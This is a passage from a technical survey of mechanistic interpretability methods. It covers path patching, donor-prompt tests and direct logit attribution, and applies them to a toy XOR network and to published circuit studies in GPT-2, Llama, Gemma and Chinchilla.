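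The 88% figure comes from patching entire outputs, which can reach the logits by any route. It shows where the signal starts, and the path tests on the S-Inhibition heads' values show that the signal reaches those heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues add evidence by pairing each of the four S-Inhibition heads with each of nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, and replacing both outputs with those from a three-name prompt. In all 36 pairs, replacing one head reduced the effect of replacing the other, as expected if the heads act in sequence. This overlap ranged from 0.004 to 0.503 logits, so some pairs are hardly connected.

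The same experiments show why the direction of patching matters when searching for upstream heads. Noising ranks all nine among the 26 most important heads, but denoising misses eight of them, because restoring one head's clean output does nothing when no name repeats in the prompt and the rest of the chain is inactive.

If the middle heads are relays, the computing has to happen upstream of them. The position where the repeated name first occurred cannot be read from any single token, because it depends on a match between S1 and S2. A duplicate-token head that attends to S1 because the two tokens match would compute this position by choosing what to copy, like the selecting heads among the hard cases above. The evidence for this computation is weaker than the evidence for the relay. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the two duplicate-token heads attend to earlier occurrences of the same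 token in random text, but they did not check whether the heads' query-key weights detect matches or whether their value-output weights copy positions. They also did not work out how the induction heads supply a position, and they could not explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to S2.

### From scattered heads to a chain

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (Dang, Nouwen and Poesio, 2026), path patching led to a different interpretation than ordinary patching had. The task was to continue sentences such as "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", where "them" is a natural next word. In the corrupted version, "bike" replaces "sister", which makes "her" the better choice.

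Path patching by layer in Qwen3-1.7B found only one attention layer with a direct effect on the output, layer 23, where heads 12 and 13 have the strongest influence. Patching individual heads had changed the probability of "them" at many layers, which on its own suggests that a broad group of heads all help to choose the pronoun. Several heads in layers 15 to 21 that also had large effects in that test act on the values that layer 23 reads at the second entity ("sister").

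In the indirect-object circuit, the middle heads act on the queries of the copying heads. The route in the pronoun task is different. Replacing the queries in layer 23 had no effect, but replacing the keys or values there sharply lowered the probability of "them".

Dang and colleagues also suggest that head 9 of layer 17, the most influential of the earlier heads, builds the plural entity. This claim is less secure, because they infer it mainly from where the head attends from the last token. The path test shows that the head supplies something at "sister", but a value there can depend only on what components have written at "sister" or before, so the head's attention from the last token can't contribute to it.

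### Which function the components apply

A path score measures the effect of changing what one component receives from another, but it does not identify the function either component computes. In the toy network, tests that start from (1, 0) and change one bit at a time show that both bits reach M and both matter. The scores would be the same if M computed "a and not b" instead of a XOR b, because the two functions differ only on (0, 1). Heimersheim and Nanda likewise note that finding the important paths does not yet confirm which information each one carries.

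Two circuits in a trained model can have nearly the same connections but carry opposite signals along them. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) reproduced the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium. They also gave the model a list of coloured objects and asked for the colour of one of them. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same in both tasks. Using path patching, they found that middle heads act on the queries of the copying heads in both tasks, though mostly different middle heads in each. These heads mark the name to avoid in the indirect-object task, and appear to mark the object to look for in the colour task.

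Merullo and colleagues inferred that difference, which the path scores could not have shown, from the words the heads attend to. They checked it by blocking the heads' attention to the question. Accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, about what the model would get by choosing at random among the three listed colours. Doing this to randomly chosen heads in the same layers left accuracy at about 50%.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) also needed a separate experiment of this kind in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. They gave Gemma-2 9B sums with answers that are one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", where the expected answer is 7. Working back from the logits, they found three connected groups of heads. The middle group attends from the last equals sign to the answers in the earlier examples, which suggests that it brings the "+1" rule to the new sum. When they replaced the outputs of its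 six heads with those from a run on ordinary sums, the share of answers that were one too high fell from 86% to 0% and the model went back to normal addition, which supports this interpretation.

Adding each head's output to a run on a prompt that involves no addition, such as "2=2, 3=?", showed which digits that head made more or less likely. One head promoted the next digit up. Another promoted all higher digits, and others suppressed the original digit or the one below it. Only the summed output of nine heads behaved like "+1". Three of the nine had fallen below the 2% threshold in the path search, so a search by path scores alone would have missed part of the function.

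Even this experiment does not show where the rule comes from. The third group of heads feeds into the values of the middle group, and Ye and colleagues suggest that it detects the surprising answers in the examples. The middle heads just relay "+1" in pieces if the third group's output already contains it, but they do more than relay it if that output only marks that something was unexpected.

### What the experimenter freezes

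How MLPs are treated is the most common source of ambiguity. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small can still do the indirect-object task after the removal of any one MLP after the first, but not after the removal of all of them. MLPs are therefore necessary somewhere along the paths between heads. Merullo and colleagues also patched paths between heads and recomputed the MLPs. *APP* (2025), which speeds up the backward search by pruning heads, leaves MLPs out too. Even if one head feeds another in such a circuit, an MLP between them may compute a new variable, as M does in the toy network.

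*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation experiment, including which token positions it covers, whether it destroys or restores a signal, and whether it acts on components, single connections or unfolded paths. Researchers have evaluated published circuits with many different combinations of these choices, so the circuits' scores are not directly comparable.

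Freezing can also make a path look more specific than it is. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, studied multiple-choice questions where a remark such as "I think the answer is B" makes a model abandon a correct answer. In Gemma-2-2b they distinguished early "reader" heads, which attend to the suggested letter, from later "writer" heads, which strongly affect the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. When they patched three readers with values from a prompt without the remark, the model recovered 17 of 76 lost answers. When they also froze three writers at their values from the prompt with the remark, the model recovered only 1.

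The drop from 17 to 1 is not evidence of a dedicated connection from readers to writers, because the writers pass on the effects of other heads too. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the test with three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, those heads restored 10 answers, but only 3 when the writers were frozen.

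## Whether a route carries the inputs, a request or the result

Path patching shows that one component's output matters to another, but not what that output contains. A route between two token positions might carry an operand, an instruction about what to look up, or a finished answer. An experimenter can tell these apart by choosing donor and recipient prompts so that each would produce a different output after the patch. The donor sentences that distinguished name information from position information in the indirect-object task worked this way.

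### Predicting the patched answer

The experimenter starts from an algorithm the model might be using and lists its intermediate variables. For each variable, they predict what the algorithm would output if that variable took its donor value and everything else kept its recipient value. They then patch the route and see which prediction the model's output matches.

In the toy network, head A copies bit a, MLP M computes V = a XOR b, and head C copies V. With (0, 1) as the recipient and (1, 0) as the donor, V is 1 in both runs, so the usual patching effect is undefined. But copying A's output into the recipient run combines the donor's a = 1 with the recipient's b = 1, and V becomes 0. Mixing the two prompts' inputs produces an answer that neither run gives, so A carries an input. Copying M's output changes nothing, as expected if M carries the result.

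An unchanged answer could also mean that M has no influence. A second donor, (0, 0), rules this out because its V is 0.

| State copied into (0, 1) | V with donor (1, 0) | V with donor (0, 0) | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of A | 0 | 1 | a |
| Output of M | 1 | 0 | V |
| Output of C | 1 | 0 | V |
| Stream at position 2, after A and before M | 1 | 0 | a and b |

The last row shows the main weakness of the test, which patching sweeps share. Patching in a state that carries all the inputs produces the same answers as patching in a state that carries the result. If a patch produces the donor's answer, the experimenter has to patch smaller pieces to find out which the state held.

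M and C still get the same result, as in ordinary patching. But the test shows that each term M reads carries a single bit while M's output carries V, as the working definitions require of a computing component.

### Base-digit extraction

Darade and Thorat applied this design to a task with a textbook formula that specifies every intermediate quantity. Their transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and output the digit at that position when N is written in base B:

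digit = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod B" means the remainder after division by B. For example, 200 = 12 · 16 + 8, so in base 16 the answer is 8 for D = 0 and 12 for D = 1. Three ten-layer models were trained from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. On combinations of N and B held out from training, they were right 99.83% of the time on average.

The formula suggests that a model first computes Bᴰ, then the quotient N / Bᴰ, and finally the remainder. Linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to the model's internal states, made this seem plausible. At the token that holds D, they explained practically all the variance in Bᴰ at layer 0, compared with 25% for linear functions of the raw numbers N, B and D. At layer 2, they explained 96% of the variance in the quotient, compared with 50% for the raw numbers. The final answer was easiest to read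 late in the model, at the positions that produce the output. These results could suggest that the model computes the quotient at the D token and sends it to the output positions.

Blocking attention from the output positions to the D token showed that they mainly need it early:

| Layers in which they cannot read the D token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| All | 32.06% |
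| 4–9 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |

The most important reading happens in layer 1, when the D token has gone through only one layer of processing. This is evidence against the idea that the quotient is refined before the outputs use it, but it isn't conclusive, because probes could already decode the quotient well at that stage.

In the decisive experiment, Darade and Thorat changed only what the output positions read from the D token. At every layer, they took the keys and values for that reading from a donor run and left the D token's own stream and all other routes unchanged. Each donor differed from the recipient in exactly one of N, B and D. The middle columns of the table show the predicted answers for an invented recipient with N = 200, B = 16 and D = 1, whose unpatched answer is 12. The last column shows the actual results for all three models.

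| Donor | If the route carries D | If it carries Bᴰ | If it carries the rounded quotient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 100 instead | 12 | 12 | 6 | 100% of answers unchanged |
| B = 10 instead | 12 | 4 | 4 | 100% of answers unchanged |
| D = 0 instead | 8 | 8 | 8 | Donor's answer in 99.84% of cases |

Only the first hypothesis fits all three rows. The quotient can be read from the D token, but the output positions take only D from that token. Darade and Thorat suggest that the unused quantities are there because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so processing that is useful at the output positions may also produce related quantities at other tokens.

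Swapping the route in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three models. The information about D therefore arrives over several layers.

N, B and D could still meet somewhere else before they reach the output. To check, Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that is sufficient for the task. They kept about a fifth of the candidate connections and still got 93.40% accuracy. N, B and D reached the output positions along mostly separate routes. Of the 18 connections between positions found in at least one of the three models, 17 appeared in all three. This is weaker evidence than the donor test, because other sets of connections might also be sufficient. It suggests that the digit is computed at the output positions, but Darade and Thorat did not examine how, and the components there may follow the textbook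 formula.

### Operands and results in language models

Pretrained language models seem to divide arithmetic in a similar way. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) was among the first papers to test this with donor prompts. It gave GPT-J questions such as "What is the sum of 14 and 18?" and copied in the output of one attention layer or one MLP at one token from a second question. The two questions had different results in one condition and the same result in the other, as with 14 + 18 and 25 + 7. Copying should have an effect in both conditions if the layer carries operands, but only in the first if it carries the result.

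When the two prompts had different results, attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20 had strong effects at the last token. When the results were equal, attention had the same profile across layers, still peaking at layer 13, but the effect of the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 largely disappeared. The table shows what share of the total MLP effect came from MLPs at the last token in the upper half of the model. Goat is LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic.

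| Condition | GPT-J | Pythia 2.8B | LLaMA 7B | Goat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results differ | 40.2% | 43.2% | 36.1% | 33.5% |
| Results equal | 4.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 7.4% |

Part of this drop comes from the way Stolfo and colleagues measured effects. If r is the donor's result, r′ the recipient's, P a probability before the patch and P* the same probability after it, their score is

effect = ½ · [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)]

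When r and r′ are equal, this simplifies to (P* − P)² / (2 · P · P*), which is tiny for small changes in probability. A patch that lowers the probability of the shared result by 10% scores less than 0.006. The difference between the attention and MLP profiles is more convincing than the size of the drop, because the formula treats both alike and only the MLPs' peak moved.

In two control tasks, the same late MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect when GPT-J only had to repeat a number from the prompt and 4.2% when it recalled facts. They therefore do more in arithmetic than output a number.

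### When the operands arrive

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, narrowed down the transfer in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. They gave it sums of three numbers and restricted its computation in three stages:

1. For layers 0 to 14, they replaced each token's state with its average over many prompts that have the same token in that place. This erases anything the state has picked up about the other numbers.
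2. In layers 15 and 16, only the last token could attend to the other tokens.
3. From layer 17 on, no token could read from any other, except from the marker at the start of the text.

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solves, but extending the first stage by one more layer made its performance collapse.

This also shows that the transfer in the restricted model carries the separate operands to the last token. The second number's token never receives any information about the first number, so it can't add the two and send their sum to the end. The full model might still form partial sums that it doesn't need, but its own transfer happens in the same place. Blocking the last token's attention to the other tokens in layer 15 alone caused a large drop on every arithmetic task tested, and doing so in layer 16 affected all but two.

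Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in these two layers from the restricted model, and the model kept 95.5% accuracy. Three of the remaining five heads each attend to a different operand, as one would expect of relays.

The pattern has limits. The restricted model solved at most 2% of word problems and short Python programs, even though the full model solved nearly all of them. In Pythia and GPT-J, the transfer takes seven or eight layers, and the restricted versions solved only about 62–65% of the two-number additions that the full models solve.

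Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, found a boundary at almost the same depth with ordinary patching. In sums of two numbers, copying the last token's state from a donor prompt had no effect up to layer 16 and produced the donor's sum every time from layer 17 on. Removing all attention from layer 18 on left at least 99.9% of answers correct. (Yan counts layers from 1, Mamidanna and colleagues from 0.)

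Yan calls this the "result-writing boundary", but the patch can't show that the result exists there. A last token that held both operands would also produce the donor's sum, as the stream before M does in the toy network. Other evidence suggests that the sum forms later. Mamidanna and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the last token's state after each layer, and the right answer became clearly visible only around layer 24. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes the layer 20 MLP as building intermediate features. The answer is among the top five tokens in that MLP's output only 5.1% of the time, and the output does not amplify what the stream already contains.

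However, how much a component stands out is an unreliable guide to what it does. In the same study of circuit explainers, two heads in layers 26 and 28 stand out because their outputs often rank the right answer near the top. But both attend mostly to the start-of-text marker instead of the numbers, and removing either one leaves accuracy at 100%.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, report a similar mismatch in GPT-NeoX-20B. They patched attention outputs at the last token between prompts that differ in one operand or in the operator, such as 78 + 62 and 78 − 62. Layers 12 to 19 appear to bring in information about the operands and operator, and swapping the operator at layer 14 alone lowered the probability of the right answer by more than 30%. But when they decoded attention outputs into words, the plus sign became reliably visible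 only at layer 37, so decoding alone would have placed its arrival more than 20 layers too late.

Their results otherwise support the division between attention and MLPs. Each operand was the top word after some attention layer in nearly half of the prompts, and neither was after any MLP. They did not find this division in GPT-2 XL, but that model can't do the arithmetic, so its MLPs may have no result to form.

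*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) builds on this division. It looks for circuits that handle individual digits, and searches only the layers that operand information has reached.

### Calculation inside attention

The step from operands to result is easier to see in small trained models. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies modular addition, in which totals wrap around like hours on a clock. Linear probes can predict the answer only after the second layer's MLP. The MLP's input closely resembles the sum of what attention copies from each operand separately. By the working definitions, attention relays the operands and the MLP computes the total.

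*Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) tests a network without attention, an MLP that receives the embeddings of both numbers side by side. It learned modular multiplication as well as a transformer did and generalised sooner. Attention is therefore unnecessary for this task once both numbers are in one place, although a transformer may still use it for more than moving information between positions.

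In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) argue that attention can take over part of the calculation. They trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to a three-digit number, then removed the MLP and counted how many output digits were still correct. Some models had a mixture of experts, which splits the MLP into smaller networks and sends each token to only one of them.

| MLP during training | Digits still right without it |
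|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% |
| Ordinary, but only as wide as one expert | 23.7% |
| Mixture of experts | 44.3% |
| Mixture of experts with random, fixed assignment | 49.1% |

Attention evidently does more when each token has less MLP capacity, but these scores do not show that attention combines digits. A rule that adds 7 to the last digit, always adds 1 to the tens digit and leaves the hundreds digit unchanged gets about 91% of the output digits right over all three-digit inputs. Each step depends on a single digit, so a head could apply it with a fixed linear map while copying that digit, and would still be a relay by the working definitions.

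Smithline and Mascioli found the advantage for carries of every length, so attention may do some combining. On modular addition, where the answer always depends on both numbers, both models had low accuracy without the MLP. The mixture of experts got 7.5% right and the ordinary model 1.3%, compared with 0.9% by guessing.

Attention patterns are weaker evidence. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) identifies separate heads for digit sums and for carries in small addition models, based on where the heads attend. Those heads may only move the digits that the MLP uses for each subtask.

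A carry is an intermediate result that may be hard to isolate when a model writes out its calculation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) replaces the states of the last eight tokens before the model works on the next column with states from donor problems that have the opposite carry. If those states held the carry, the digit in that column should change to match the donor's carry. The patch favoured the predicted digit in only 42.2% of cases and never produced the complete predicted answer. The experiment used only 15 pairs of problems, so it can't rule out that a few states hold the carry, but the carry could also be spread over more tokens or layers.

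### Requests in retrieval tasks

When the answer is in the prompt, the last token might receive a request (a representation of what to look for) and use it to find the answer later. Variengien and Winsor (2025) tested this in *Look Before You Leap* with prompts that pair a short story with a question about it. For example, the donor prompt might ask for the city in a story set in Valencia, while the recipient prompt asks for the main character's name in a story about Bob in Paris. The researchers copied the donor's state at the last position into the recipient, one layer of Pythia-2.8B at a time.

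| Layer of the patch | Answer | Example | What the state carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 | Recipient's question, recipient's story | Bob | Nothing specific to the question yet |
| 15–16 | Donor's question, recipient's story | Paris | The request |
| After 27 | Donor's question, donor's story | Valencia | The answer |

"Paris", in the middle row, is not the answer to either prompt, so the patch cannot have carried a finished answer. With the patch applied in these layers, the model answered the donor's question about the recipient's story as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts.

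Variengien and Winsor repeated the experiment with 18 models, from 125 million to 70 billion parameters, on 15 tasks that included translation and code. They kept the 106 pairs of model and task in which the model was at least 70% accurate. In 98 of these pairs, the probability of the mixed answer was at least 70% of the model's usual probability for a right answer. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models.

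The patch leaves the model in a state that mixes the donor's question with the recipient's story, which might make it behave unusually. To check this, the patched runs were compared with runs on ordinary prompts that combine the same question and story. Attention heads contributed on average 11% less to the answer after the patch than on these prompts, and MLPs contributed about 5% more, so the later layers seem to work much as usual.

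The request does more than control where heads attend. When Variengien and Winsor forced every head to attend to the story as it would under the other question, the answer to that question got a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.69 after patching the whole state. They suspect that late MLPs still had access to the original question and lowered the probability of the new answer.

They also think that the model works out the request mainly at the question's tokens, and that attention moves it to the last position around layer 15. If so, the state at the last position relays the request, and the heads that use it compute which part of the story answers it.

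### Different forms of a request

A request can identify its target in several ways. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed donors that separate three of them. In a simplified version of their example, the recipient prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The donor states that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. After patching the last token, the possible answers are:

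| What the state carries | Answer |
|---|---|
| The place of the right pair in the list (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the item itself (pie) | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

"Pie" is also the donor's own answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed another experiment to distinguish a pointer to an item from a finished answer.

All three signals mattered. With 20 groups in the list, Gemma 2 2B relied almost entirely on place for groups at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, place accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the other two signals mattered more. A model combining all three signals matched the language model's predictions with 95% agreement. Previous studies that used only two or three groups mostly found the place signal, so a donor test on short lists can miss part of what a route carries.

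### When the question comes first

Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, traced requests to individual heads in Llama-70B. Each prompt lists items and asks for one of a certain kind, such as a fruit. The researchers took the query vectors of 79 heads at the end of a donor prompt that asks for a fruit, and copied only those vectors into a recipient prompt that asks for a vehicle from a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the recipient's list in 86.3% of cases.

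In another version, the donor's list contained no fruit, so the donor run had no valid answer to pass on. The patch still worked in 80% of cases, which is strong evidence that the query vectors carry the criterion.

The keys supply the items' properties. When Sen Sharma and colleagues also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item, the model chose the unrelated item 78.3% of the time. The heads compare the criterion with these properties when they set their attention weights, so they compute which item fits, even though they copy its content unchanged.

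When the question comes before the list, however, copying the query vectors has almost no effect, apparently because the model checks each item against the question as it reads the list and marks the one that fits. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced the states of all the items with states from runs on other questions, chosen so that only one item was marked. That item fitted neither the donor's question nor the recipient's, but the model still chose it when they patched the end of the prompt in early to middle layers. The same marks had little influence when the question came after the list.

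The same model can therefore compute the match in different places, depending on the order of the text. When the question comes last, the model computes the match at the end of the prompt, where the last token receives a request and applies it. When the question comes first, the model computes the match at the items themselves, and the last token looks up the result. The two methods overlap to some extent, since query vectors from question-first prompts still worked in 39.8% of cases when copied into question-last prompts.

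## Direct effects and the heads that copy the answer

Wherever a model computes an answer, some component has to write it into the residual stream at the last position, because the logits are computed from there. A component's direct effect is its contribution to the logits, excluding any effect through later components. Researchers can calculate the direct effects of all components from a single run, so finding the heads that write the answer at the last position takes little compute, but direct effects reveal much less about where the answer came from.

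### Splitting a logit into contributions

The final residual stream h at the last position is the sum of that token's embedding and the outputs c₁, c₂, … of all heads and MLPs there. A normalisation step divides h by a scale σ, which grows with the length of h, and the output matrix then scores each token w with its own vector u_w. Therefore

logit(w) = (h · u_w) / σ = (embedding · u_w) / σ + Σₖ (cₖ · u_w) / σ

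Each term (cₖ · u_w) / σ is one component's direct contribution to the logit of w. Researchers call splitting a logit this way direct logit attribution. Replacing u_w with u_Mary − u_John splits the logit difference between the two names instead. Some models also subtract an average and add a constant during normalisation, but both steps are linear and don't affect the argument.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) further splits each attention layer's contribution by the token the heads read from. After "A report about the Impressionists", GPT-2 small gives "has" a logit 3.1 higher than "have", and the method traces this to "report", the word the verb has to agree with. A state deep in the network mixes information from several tokens, so the method also estimates each token's share of the state. Suppose the state at one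 position adds 10 logits and the state at another adds 4. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first state and a quarter of the second, its share is 10/2 + 4/4 = 6 logits.

The sum is exact for the run that supplies σ. It becomes an approximation when a researcher uses it to predict the result of a patch, because the patch also changes σ. Suppose that a patch changes one component's output from c to c′ and that no later component responds. With σ held fixed, the logit changes by (c′ − c) · u_w / σ, which is the direct effect. If the scale becomes σ′, the actual change is different, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) show in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*:

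change in logit = (σ/σ′) · direct effect + (σ/σ′ − 1) · original logit

In an invented example, the original logit is 15, removing a head has a direct effect of −0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. The logit falls by only 0.21, because the smaller scale raises everything that remains by 2%. With the same direct effect and scale ratio, a logit difference of 3.5 falls by 0.44, which is much closer to the direct effect. The approximation is therefore safer for logit differences than for single logits.

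### Direct and total effects in the toy network

A total effect includes the responses of all later components, so measuring it requires a patched run. In the toy network, where A and C only copy and M computes V, the direct and total effects are very different. The table again uses the clean prompt (1, 0) and the corrupted prompt (0, 0).

| Component patched | Position it writes to | Direct effect | Total effect |
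|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| M | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| C | 3 | 100% | 100% |

M and C tied under ordinary patching, but their direct effects differ. C has a high direct effect even though it only copies the answer. M scores zero because it writes at position 2 and the logits come from position 3. Every other component away from the last position also has zero direct effect, however much it computes.

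A large direct effect doesn't rule out computation either. If the network brought both bits to position 3 and M combined them there, M would write V straight into the logits and score 100%. By contrast, the amplifier E from earlier has three times the direct effect of C but only enlarges what C delivers. A large direct effect shows that a component writes to the output, but other tests are needed to establish what it does with its inputs.

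### The name movers of GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues found the name movers in the first step of their path patching, when they searched for heads that directly affect the logits. Only a few of the 144 heads had a large direct effect. Replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing those of 10.7 and 11.10 raised it.

They suspected that the three helpful heads attend to the right name and copy it, and they checked this in three ways:

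- **Attention.** On average, the heads give 0.59 of their attention to the indirect object.
- **Attention and output together.** Across 500 sentences, the more a head attends to a name, the more its output points towards that name's logit. The correlation is above 0.81.
- **Copy score.** They took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's value-output matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that attends only to that name. The copy score is the share of 1,000 samples in which the name is among the top five tokens. All three heads scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

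The two harmful heads also attend to names, but they write in the opposite direction. Their copy score, computed with the sign of their matrices reversed, is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative name movers make the model's predictions less confident and so limit its loss when it makes mistakes.

Because Wang and colleagues recomputed the MLPs, the "direct" path from head 9.9 to the logits can pass through the MLPs of layers 9, 10 and 11, unlike in the formula above. The search alone therefore doesn't prove that the heads write the name in a form that the output matrix can read. The correlation and the copy score are better evidence that they do, because neither involves a later MLP.

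### Whether a name mover computes

The copy score tests what a head does with a name once it attends to it. It does not test how the head comes to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The value-output matrix is the same on every prompt, so the choice between the names depends on the attention weights A_Mary and A_John. Their ratio depends on the difference between two attention scores s, each of which measures how well the key at a name matches the query at END:

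A_Mary / A_John = exp(s_Mary − s_John)

Suppose both names start with a score of 4, and a signal in the query subtracts 2 from the score of the name in the repeated place. If that name is "John", then "Mary" gets 88% of their shared attention. If the signal marks the place of "Mary" instead, the shares reverse and the head outputs mostly "John", although its weights and the states at both names stay the same.

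This signal has to arrive through the query, because tokens can only attend backwards and so the keys at the two names in the opening clause can't depend on which name the sentence repeats later. The signal comes from the S-Inhibition heads. When Wang and colleagues reversed it, the name movers attended to the first "John" and copied it instead.

Whether a name mover computes anything therefore depends on the variable:

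| Variable | Where it exists before the name mover acts | What the name mover does |
|---|---|---|
| The word at a given place, such as "Mary" | In the stream at that place | Relays it |
| The place of the repeated name | In the S-Inhibition heads' output at END | Uses it to set its attention |
| The right answer, as a word | In no single input | Computes it |

The last row assumes the prompts vary both the names and their order. If every prompt opens with "Mary and John", the position of the repeated name determines the answer. The S-Inhibition heads' output then already contains the answer, and by the working definitions the name mover only relays it.

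The name mover needs both the place signal and the names to produce the selected word, which is not yet at END when the head acts. Wang and colleagues describe the place signal as a pointer, and following a pointer is about the simplest way to combine two inputs. The name movers play no part in detecting that a name is repeated, so the model has already computed that variable before they act.

Name movers also differ from C in the toy network in what an engineer could make them do. No change to C can turn a XOR b into a AND b, but an engineer could rewrite a name mover's query-key part to make the model output the first name in the sentence, whether or not that name is repeated. A head that received only the finished answer could not do this when the answer was the second name. It is therefore reasonable to call the name movers relays for names and computing components for the answer, as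 long as the claim states which variable it concerns.

### Picking the answer letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, found heads of the same kind in a much larger model, Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects. Chinchilla 70B gives the right letter for 68% of the questions. Smaller models from the same family, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, score 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7-billion model reaches 32% when it chooses the text of an answer instead of its letter, so it seems to have some of the knowledge but not the ability to turn it into a letter.

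Lieberum and colleagues calculated the direct effect of every head and MLP on the right letter's logit, relative to the average logit of the four letters. The model has 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, but 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of all positive direct effects. Patching all 45 components at once from a question with a different right answer recovered most of the model's accuracy on that question.

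They sorted the heads by where they attend from the last token:

| Type of head | Where it attends |
|---|---|
| Correct letter | The letter of the right answer |
| Uniform | All four letters about equally |
| Single letter | Mostly one letter, whichever answer is right |
| Amplification | The last few tokens |

Only the first type clearly selects an answer. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that amplification heads, which occur late in the network, strengthen information that is already in the residual stream. If so, they are relays with large direct effects, like E in the toy network. Most single-letter heads can't identify the right answer alone, because their behaviour doesn't seem to depend on which answer is right.

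Total effects differed from direct effects for several components. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Lieberum and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for this, but they suggest that later layers may weaken logits that are too strong. Head 18 of layer 24 showed the opposite pattern, with a large total effect that comes mainly through other heads. It attends to the text of the right answer and supplies the queries of the correct-letter heads.

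This route makes sense because each letter comes before its answer's text in the prompt, so the state at "B" can't reflect whether the text after it is correct. It can only reflect the answers before it, which would let a head find some answers by elimination. Selecting the right letter therefore has to depend largely on the query.

### What the letter heads match

To find out what the queries and keys contain, Lieberum and colleagues reduced them to three dimensions per head, without a loss of performance. In head 62 of layer 40, which has the largest direct effect of all, the keys of the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries point towards the corner of the right answer. They suspected that the three dimensions encode "the Nth item in the list", and tested this by changing the prompts:

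- Replacing line breaks with full stops or semicolons, or removing the introductory sentence, made little difference.
- With random capital letters as labels, patching the reduced queries and keys still recovered between a third and a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, the whole model performed poorly, and the heads paid almost no attention to the numbers.

The dimensions seem to encode the item's place to some extent, and also something specific to the letters A, B, C and D. The values encode the letter, so a head's output depends on which letter it copies.

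Under the working definitions, whether these heads relay or compute the answer depends on the labels. On ordinary prompts, the second item is always "B", so the place determines the letter. If the query identifies the right place, it already contains the answer in another form, and the head relays it. When the labels are in random order, the place alone doesn't determine the letter. A head that combines the place with the label found there computes the answer letter, as a name mover computes the answer name. The heads were only partly successful at this.

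None of this explains how the model determines which answer is right. Head 18 of layer 24 has to pick the right text before the letter heads can pick the letter, and how it does so is still an open question. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately left knowledge retrieval out of their study.

### Attribution graphs with fixed attention

Direct logit attribution applies only to the last step, from components to logits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to earlier steps in *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a substitute for a model's MLPs that is made of features. Features are units that often correspond to recognisable concepts, and only a few are active at a time. An attribution graph for a single prompt shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

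To make these contributions add up, Ameisen and colleagues hold the normalisation scales at the values from that prompt, as in the formula above. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. Each feature's input (before its activation threshold) is then a sum of terms, each of the form

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

where the weight includes every route from s to t through the fixed attention heads and the residual stream.

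Fixing the attention patterns removes the step in which a head selects where to attend. In the invented name mover example, the attention shares would be fixed at 88% and 12%, and the graph would show "Mary" contributing most to the output. It would not show the signal that produced those shares as a cause. Every head in such a graph therefore appears as a relay, regardless of what it does in the model.

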